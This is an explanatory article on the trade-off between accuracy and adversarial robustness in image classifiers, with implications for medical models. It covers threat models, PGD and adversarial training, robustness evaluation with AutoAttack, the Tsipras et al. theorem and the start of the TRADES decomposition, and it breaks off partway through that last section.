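# The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness in deep learning, and what it means for medical models

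## Standard accuracy, adversarial robustness and how each is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input in order to cause an error. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack this ability. A change that no person would notice can make a network confidently misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Researchers can train networks to resist such changes, but these networks often make more mistakes on unmodified inputs.

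Two papers still shape how people discuss this trade-off. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for one constructed data distribution no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts and built a training method, TRADES, that balances one against the other. The trade-off matters in medicine because standard accuracy determines how many patients a model gets wrong in ordinary use. Engineers building medical models may also want to use an unusual component, such as a new activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), without knowing how it affects accuracy or robustness.

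### Two averages over the same data

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. When there are only two labels, +1 and −1, a single score f(x) is enough. The classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

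Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, so as to make a loss L(x, y; θ) small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. It stands in for a plain count of mistakes, which changes in jumps and so gives no hint about which way to move the weights. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low expected loss,

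E[ L(x, y; θ) ],

where E is the average over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution. Standard accuracy is the matching count: the probability that the classifier's label for x is y, which testers estimate as the share of unmodified test inputs it gets right. Zhang and colleagues call this natural accuracy, and natural error is one minus it.

Robustness changes one thing inside the average. Let Δ be the set of changes that an adversary may make to an input. The goal is now a low expected worst-case loss,

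E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier gives the right label to x + δ for every δ in Δ. Robust error is one minus that, or the probability that at least one δ in Δ causes a wrong label. Because Δ includes δ = 0, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, and the two are equal when Δ contains only zero.

### What the adversary may do

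Robust accuracy is defined only for a given Δ. The threat model specifies Δ, usually with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit ε on that size. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single input value moves. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The threat model also specifies what the adversary knows. In the white-box setting, which most of this literature assumes, the adversary knows the network's architecture and weights. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or attack a similar network and hope that the attack also works on the target.

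The most common budget for small colour images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A computer stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary may therefore change every red, green and blue value in the image at once, each independently and by up to 8 steps. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these values.

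With an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5 on the same images, the adversary can change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each. Robust accuracies under the two norms are therefore not comparable, and a network trained against attacks under one norm may do poorly against attacks under the other.

The choice of 8/255 is a convention. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued for a smaller budget on the principle that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below 1/255, which 8-bit storage already discards. The larger budget rests on the looser idea that a person still sees the same picture. The budget does have an upper limit, because an adversary who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry,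 Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this point about an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is possible only if the attack was weak.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes do so much damage, and here the worst case has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per input value, and call y·f(x) the margin, which is positive when the classification is right. Under an ℓ∞ budget the adversary's best move is to shift every input by ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. Each weight then costs ε times its absolute value, and

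worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), with label +1, a margin of 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. An adversary who can change each value by up to ε = 0.1 lowers the first and third values and raises the second, which gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and a margin of 0.75. The margin falls by 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. To flip this prediction, the adversary would need ε above 1.1/3.5, or about 0.31.

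Three inputs make the adversary look feeble. Now give the classifier 3,072 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 takes 0.96 off the margin, although no single value contributes more than about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel: if a coin toss decides the direction of each 8-step move, the margin typically shifts by only 0.017, some 55 times less. (For an ℓ2 adversary the cost is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector; Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general rule for any such norm.)

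The gap between chosen and random changes appears in real networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on images with random noise of the same size reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

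No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so the attacker has to search for it. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each one. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the network as if it were linear and, in a single step, changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

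Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. It starts from the original image plus a random perturbation inside the budget, computes the gradient there, moves every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y; θ)) ),

where Π is the clipping. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven such steps could cover a distance of 14, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region and still change course.

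Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. It aims at

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, substitutes the perturbed images for the originals while keeping their labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The next batch faces fresh attacks on the updated network. With 7-step PGD every update needs about eight gradient computations in place of one.

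The evidence that this works is mainly empirical. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the exact worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the weights, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests, but does not prove, that no nearby perturbation was much worse. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training. Networks trained on one-step FGSM attacks at large ε overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

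### Upper estimates, lower bounds and masked gradients

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but an attack tries only some of them. If the attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the network is not robust on that example. If it finds none, the network may be robust there, or the attack may have missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, with the same weights each time, and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

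Gradient masking causes much worse errors. It makes a network look robust because the gradients no longer help an attacker find harmful perturbations, even though those perturbations still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. Some of the defences used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness that made any single gradient unreliable, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Numerical instability or an awkward component can also mask gradients by accident, so a high robustness score for an unusual architecture is a reason for suspicion.

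Rescaling a network's outputs can make it look more robust than it is. If the scores for three labels are 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them by 1,000 leaves the prediction unchanged, but the network now gives the top label a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under a strong PGD variant that used cross-entropy, but 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full test. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, but anyone who ran only the usual attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

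That full test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

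AutoAttack, a set of attacks, has become the common way to measure adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. Because other attacks may lower some models' accuracy further, RobustBench also shows a best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

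Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, and attacks without gradients should not beat attacks that use them. Random sampling should not find harmful perturbations that PGD misses. A larger ε should raise the attack's success rate, and an unlimited ε should bring it to 100%. In Croce and Hein's test, a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues showed one of these signs. Its accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient-based attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat passing these checks as sufficient evidence that a defence is free of masking, although the checks do not catch every case.

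A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction at a given input. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a linear classifier, the margin formula provides a certificate. For deep networks, an exact calculation usually takes too much compute, so many methods instead compute a region that contains every output the network could produce from the allowed inputs. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in that region, the prediction is certified. The region also contains outputs that no allowed input would produce, so the method can fail to certify a point that is robust.

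An attack and a certificate together bracket a model's true robust accuracy. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a certificate gave 93.32%, so the true value is known to within a percentage point. Such tight brackets are unusual on harder data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, with a method that adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent prediction. The guarantee covers ℓ2 changes below 0.5, so the total change allowed across the image is about equal to moving one colour value by half its range. It applies to the noise-averaged classifier, not to the underlying network.

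### Noise, blur and a new hospital

Corruption robustness is accuracy under noise, blur, compression and similar changes that arise without an adversary, such as blur from a patient moving or the tint of a badly stained slide. A model can have corruption robustness without adversarial robustness, or the reverse, as the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 shows. If half of the weights are positive and half negative, brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change the score, but an adversary with a budget of 8/255 can reduce the margin by 0.96. If all the weights are positive, an image of the positive class with a margin of 2 is safe from that adversary, but dimming the image by 50/255 lowers the score by about 6 and flips the prediction. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't guarantee accuracy under this dimming, which is far outside the threat model.

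Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted ones. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, trained a common network, ResNet-18, to sort colorectal tissue images into nine classes. It reached 90.68% accuracy on clean images. They then applied random corruptions and recorded how often the prediction stayed correct, which was 66.03% of the time under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but barely better under motion blur, at 40.74%. These were simulated corruptions of one benchmark dataset, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a clinic.

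Neither average at the start of this section measures performance at a new hospital. Both are taken over the same data distribution, and the adversary only perturbs images from it. A new hospital changes the distribution itself, with other scanners, other patients and a different mix of diseases. A network could be perfectly robust around every image from the old hospital and still fail at the new one, because the new images are not small perturbations of the old ones. It could also perform well at the new hospital and fail under attack. Zhao makes the general point that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shifts in the data do not imply. Finding out how a model will perform at another site requires testing it on data from that site.

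### The expected bonus

Adversarial training seems as if it should also improve standard accuracy, because it resembles data augmentation. In data augmentation, practitioners routinely add shifted, flipped or cropped copies of each image to the training set, which teaches the network to ignore changes that don't affect the correct label. A perturbation of 8/255 doesn't affect the correct label either, and PGD searches for the perturbed copies that the network is most likely to misclassify. Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation.

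Early results supported the view that adversarial training acts as data augmentation. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84% by training on attacked images as well as clean ones. A larger network, which overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14% when trained without attacks, averaged 0.78% when trained with them. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit, mostly on MNIST, when they trained on few examples. The benefit shrank as they added data, and on the full training sets the adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones. The augmentation view makes this hard to explain, because every perturbed image still shows the same object and carries the right label.

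## The 2018 result: accuracy that rests on features an adversary can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to patterns in the data that predict the label well on ordinary inputs but can point to the wrong label after a small change to the input. A robust classifier has to ignore these patterns, so it loses the accuracy an ordinary classifier gains from them unless something else in the data carries the same information. Their proof makes this precise with a constructed distribution that is simple enough to work out by hand.

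### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values, or features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are independent draws from a normal distribution that leans slightly towards the label:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

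xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1) for i = 2, …, d + 1

N(ηy, 1) stands for a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, and η is a small positive number.

For example, with d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the strong feature x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean is shifted towards the label by only 0.03 while its noise has a standard deviation of 1. Its sign gives the right label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same 0.03 shift, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations away from the label, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

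Now let an adversary change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is twice η. The adversary shifts each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label, and the mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y. Its sign is now wrong 99.87% of the time, so a classifier that uses the average has a robust accuracy of about 0.1%. No one could spot the shift in any single weak feature, where it is tiny next to the noise. The same budget does nothing to the strong feature, which moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. (In this step the paper prints the variance of one weak feature, 1, where the variance of the average, 1/d, belongs. The printed formula would give the averaging classifier about 49% under attack, while the text correctly puts it below 1%.)

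Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the weak features non-robust. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an allowed perturbation can reverse the feature. Zhao, who uses a version of the same task as a standard example, points out that such features are still useful and may be what gives a classifier its excellent standard accuracy.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the adversary's budget. The accuracies below follow from the same numbers.

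| Budget ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

With an attack budget of ε = 0.01, the weak features are still more accurate under attack than the strong feature. They fall behind it at about ε = 0.014, and from ε = 0.03 they are no better than chance. A robust classifier therefore loses little accuracy in this task as long as ε stays well below η.

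### Why no classifier can have both

Theorem 2.1 of the paper covers every possible classifier for the task, not just these two. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

The theorem assumes that p is at least 0.5 and below 1. With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Above that point, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the limit by 19 points.

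The proof requires only one attack, in which the adversary leaves x₁ unchanged and shifts every weak feature by 2η away from the label. G₊ is the distribution of the weak features when the label is +1, and G₋ is their distribution when the label is −1. These distributions differ only in their means, η and −η, so the attack turns a draw from G₊ into an exact draw from G₋, and vice versa. A classifier can therefore receive four kinds of input. The table gives the true label of each kind and its share of all inputs for p = 0.95.

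| Input | Without the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = +1, weak features from G₊ | +1 (47.5%) | −1 (2.5%) |
| x₁ = +1, weak features from G₋ | −1 (2.5%) | +1 (47.5%) |
| x₁ = −1, weak features from G₊ | +1 (2.5%) | −1 (47.5%) |
| x₁ = −1, weak features from G₋ | −1 (47.5%) | +1 (2.5%) |

The inputs in each row have the same distribution with and without the attack, so the classifier gives each answer as often with the attack as without it. But the attack reverses the true label in every row, so the fraction of a row that the classifier gets right under attack must equal the fraction it gets wrong without the attack.

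A row's share under attack is at most 19 times its share without the attack, because the ratio between them is either 47.5/2.5 = 19 or 1/19. Adding up the rows shows that the accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times the standard error, and therefore at most 19δ, because the standard error is at most δ. Robust accuracy counts the worst allowed perturbation for each input, so it can't be higher than the accuracy under this attack.

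Tsipras and colleagues write the same argument in symbols. Let a be the sum of the classifier's error rates in the rows where the strong and weak features agree, and b the sum in the rows where they disagree. Then

standard error = ½ (pa + (1 − p)b)

accuracy under the attack = ½ ((1 − p)a + pb)

and, because p ≥ 0.5, the accuracy under the attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

Accuracy and robustness conflict in the rows where the strong and weak features disagree, because the input looks the same with or without an attack. On ordinary data, such a disagreement nearly always means that the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier follows the weak ones. Under attack, it nearly always means that the adversary has changed the weak features, so a robust classifier has to follow the strong one.

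Even a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution fails under the attack. The best possible classifier on ordinary data weights the evidence from each feature correctly and adds it up. With the numbers above, its standard accuracy is 99.95%, and its accuracy under the attack is about 0.6%.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the set-up somewhat misleading, because it suggests that a classifier can reach optimal accuracy with non-robust features alone. The criticism is fair, because the calculation above shows that adding the strong feature to the average of the weak ones raises accuracy by only 0.08 of a percentage point. The same paper proposes a variant in which neither kind of feature is perfect and a classifier needs both for its best accuracy on ordinary data. This variant is probably closer to real images. It does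 not refute Theorem 2.1, and the paper still treats the trade-off as fundamental.

The theorem takes the size of the loss as an input, since a fully robust classifier gives up about 1 − p in standard accuracy and whoever sets up the task chooses p. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the same paper, sets p to 0.7. With that value, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 2.3% robust accuracy, and a fully robust classifier gives up nearly 30 points of standard accuracy instead of 5. Both versions describe the choice of p as fairly arbitrary. The theorem therefore can't predict how much accuracy a robust model should lose on any real dataset. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a more general bound that ties the gap between standard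 and robust accuracy to the usefulness of the non-robust features. If those features contribute little to standard accuracy, the gap has to be small.

### What each kind of training selects

A classifier with 95% on both measures exists in this task, but Theorem 2.2 shows that ordinary training does not find it, at least for the soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier. An SVM minimises the sum of a penalty on long weight vectors and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which falls as the margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches 1. The theorem assumes the penalty is set so that the best weight vector has length 1.

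The theorem assumes weak features slightly stronger than those in the worked example, with η at least 4/√d, and a strong feature that is right at most 97.5% of the time. For d = 10,000, the minimum η is 0.04, and the adversary's ε is then 0.08.

The SVM gives every weak feature the same weight, because if two weights differed, replacing both with their average would shorten the weight vector without increasing the expected hinge loss. The weak features therefore act as one combined feature z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. Training then only has to divide the weight between x₁ and z.

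If z had a weight below 1/√2, x₁ would have the larger weight. In the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, z would sometimes fail to outweigh it, and the expected hinge loss would be more than 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.0008. If all the weight goes to z, the expected loss is below 0.0004. The SVM therefore gives z at least as much weight as x₁. Because z has the correct sign and a magnitude above 1 in 99.87% of cases, it outweighs x₁ almost every time the two disagree, and standard accuracy is above 99%. The adversary moves the mean of z from 4y to −4y, so by the same reasoning accuracy under attack is below 1%.

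Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss instead. A weak feature with weight w adds wη to the margin on average, but by the margin formula for linear classifiers it costs at least 2wη under attack, so the classifier is better off without it. Adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero and keeps only x₁, which gives a standard and a robust accuracy of p against any ε below 1. (The published proof has a sign error in this step, but the corrected step leads to the same conclusion.)

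More data would not change either outcome, because Theorem 2.2 concerns training on the whole distribution rather than a finite sample. Tsipras and colleagues chose the SVM and the 97.5% limit for mathematical convenience. They expect the proof to extend to similar methods such as logistic regression, but it does not cover deep networks.

The theorem also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another, which black-box adversaries exploit. Two ordinary classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution will both rely on the weak features, so an adversary can fool both by shifting those features away from the label, without access to either classifier.

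### From the constructed task to photographs

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off exists for this one family of distributions, against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η, for every classifier and with unlimited data. They did not prove it for photographs or any other real dataset. They argued that the trade-off is probably common because it appears in such a simple setting. The example shows that a trade-off can occur, but it is weak evidence that trade-offs are common, because they designed it so that no robust feature carries the information in the weak features, and nobody had shown that photographs are like that.

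The published version states the assumption in its discussion of the theorem, where it says that the task implicitly rules out any classifier with both standard and robust accuracy above 99%. It also addresses the objection that people seem to recognise objects accurately without being fooled by small pixel changes. If human vision is both accurate and robust, then a classifier with both properties exists for photographs, and any trade-off there comes from how engineers build and train networks.

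Tsipras and colleagues replied that there is no concrete evidence for this view of human vision. People make many mistakes on standard image benchmarks, and some networks do better than people on them. The networks may do better because they use brittle features that people don't respond to. If so, removing those features would bring the networks back towards human accuracy. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the conjecture unproven. A network could also beat people by making better use of robust features, for example to tell apart dog breeds that most people have never learned.

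The first version stated that a trade-off "provably exists" and that it explained the losses seen in practice. The published title, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, is more cautious, although the text still calls the effect an inevitable consequence of the different goals of the two kinds of training.

### Accuracy lost and gained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The experiments give the conjecture some support. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST using ordinary images, PGD-perturbed images, or batches that were half of each. They included the mixed batches to check that accuracy didn't drop merely because the adversarially trained network never saw an unmodified image. The results below are for the ℓ∞ adversary, given as standard accuracy / robust accuracy. They measured robust accuracy by attacking the networks, so the true values may be lower.

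| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Mixed batches | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% / 0.08% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% / 29.45% | 99.43% / 95.29% | 99.36% / 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% / 0.05% | 99.22% / 90.79% | 98.99% / 92.86% |
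| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% / 0.00% | 99.17% / 89.51% | 97.37% / 89.92% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.93% and lowered standard accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is about 1,260 more mistakes without an attack. The loss in standard accuracy was 2.6 points at 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255, so it slightly more than doubled each time the budget doubled. The constructed task would behave differently, because all its weak features have the same strength and become useless at the same budget. One would expect a gradual loss if images contain features of many strengths and a growing budget makes them useless a few at a time, but there could be other causes.

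Training on batches that mixed ordinary and adversarial images recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of standard accuracy lost at 8/255, but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The lack of ordinary images in training therefore explains only part of the loss in standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues describe the gain in standard accuracy as roughly proportional to the loss in robust accuracy.

On MNIST, by contrast, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05% without reducing standard accuracy. Standard accuracy rose by 0.05 points, but that is only five test images, too few to be meaningful. This fits the constructed task, where weak features remain useful if the budget is small enough. At 0.3, the largest budget, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 1.9 points. Mixed batches recovered 1.8 of those points and lowered robust accuracy by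 only 0.4, far less than a proportional trade-off would predict. Most of the loss at that budget on MNIST therefore came from the choice of training examples rather than an unavoidable conflict.

On CIFAR-10, too, adversarial training barely reduced standard accuracy when the perturbation budget was small. Against an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 20/255, it lowered standard accuracy by 0.4 points and raised robust accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70%. At 320/255, it lowered standard accuracy by 16.5 points, and robust accuracy was only 39.76%. These figures come from one training method and one type of network for each dataset, so they can't show that standard accuracy would fall as much with a better method, a larger network or more data.

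### When examples are scarce

The constructed task also shows how adversarial training can improve standard accuracy in small samples. Suppose a learner weights each weak feature by its measured correlation with the label. With 100 training examples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1, three times the true value of 0.03. The weights are then mostly noise, and the weak features together predict the right label only about 81% of the time. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a method that discards the weak ones is also more accurate on ordinary data. With 1,000 examples, the weak features reach about 98%, so discarding them lowers accuracy.

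Tsipras and colleagues explain their results on real images similarly. When there is too little data to learn a good ordinary classifier, training on perturbed images keeps the network from relying on chance patterns in the sample. This training helps only if a good classifier for the task should ignore such perturbations anyway, which seems to be the case for handwritten digits. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for classifying those photographs. In the same year, Schmidt and colleagues studied the separate question of how many more examples a robust classifier needs.

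### Which pixels a linear classifier uses

Tsipras and colleagues looked for robust and non-robust features in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel, so its weights show which pixels it uses. They compared each weight with the pixel's correlation with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|. By the margin formula, an adversary can cancel a pixel's average contribution when this correlation is below ε, so a robust classifier should use only pixels with correlations above ε.

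The classifiers roughly followed this prediction. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, including some in the background, while adversarial training put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation. Some of the background correlations were probably accidents of the training sample. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N, and a classifier trained only on those tosses can't distinguish such a difference from a real bias.

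Tsipras and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier, without adversarial training, on only the pixels most correlated with the label. As they added less correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

That comparison needs some caution because the published accuracy table for the two full classifiers contains an error. It lists a higher test accuracy under attack than on unmodified images for the adversarially trained classifier, which is impossible by definition. The pattern in the weights does not depend on those test figures, but the evidence for it comes from a linear classifier on two digits, where a single pixel can serve as a feature. In a deep network, a feature may be a texture or a shape spread over many pixels, and there is no list of feature correlations to rank.

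### What the gradients of robust networks look like

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of deep networks with respect to the input pixels as images, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed visible structure, such as the outline of the animal. The outlines appeared without any processing of the gradients beyond scaling and clipping extreme values. Networks trained against an ℓ∞ adversary had sparser gradients than those trained against an ℓ2 adversary.

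They also attacked the networks with budgets larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, they trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and attacked with 32/255. Attacks on ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the originals. For the robust networks, PGD produced images that often looked like real members of another class. Blending such an image with its original gave a series of plausible intermediate pictures, similar to those from image generators.

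This is what we would expect from the account of robust and non-robust features. If a network relies on features that small perturbations can't reverse, an attacker has to change those features visibly to change the prediction. The images are also evidence against gradient masking, as the first version of the paper noted, because following masked gradients should not produce a recognisable picture of another class.

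The evidence is visual, however. Tsipras and colleagues showed gradients for ten randomly chosen images per dataset, which guards against picking the best ones, but they did not measure how closely the gradients matched the objects. The images also do not show that the features missing from robust networks caused the drop in standard accuracy. A network could have clearer gradients but lower accuracy for another reason, such as being too small to fit both the ordinary and the perturbed images.

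## The 2019 result: natural error, boundary error and the TRADES method

Zhang and colleagues analyzed the trade-off in terms of the classifier's errors instead of the features in the data. A classifier can fail under attack because it gets the unmodified input wrong, or because it gets that input right but an allowed perturbation changes its answer. They measured these two failures separately, found an upper bound on their sum that is smooth enough to train on, and built TRADES from that bound.

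### Splitting the robust error

Natural error is one minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the probability that the classifier is right about an input but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that some allowed perturbation brings the score to zero or changes its sign. The identity is

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

If the classifier gets an input wrong, that input counts toward both natural error and robust error, because the adversary can leave it unchanged. If the classifier gets the input right, it counts toward robust error only when an allowed perturbation can change the answer, which is how boundary error is defined. No input falls into both cases, so robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error.

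Boundary error is therefore the gap between standard and robust accuracy, so it can be calculated from published results. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the ordinary network had a natural error of 7.80% and a boundary error of 92.20%. Adversarial training cut boundary error by about 55 percentage points, to 37.64%, and raised natural error by about 13 points, to 20.43%.

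### Labels that alternate in strips

To show that the two errors can conflict, Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with a single input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label alternates between −1 and +1 in strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is −1 from 0 to 0.1, +1 from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.

The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every strip correctly and so is never wrong on unmodified inputs. But every point lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so the adversary can change every prediction. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer.

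| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

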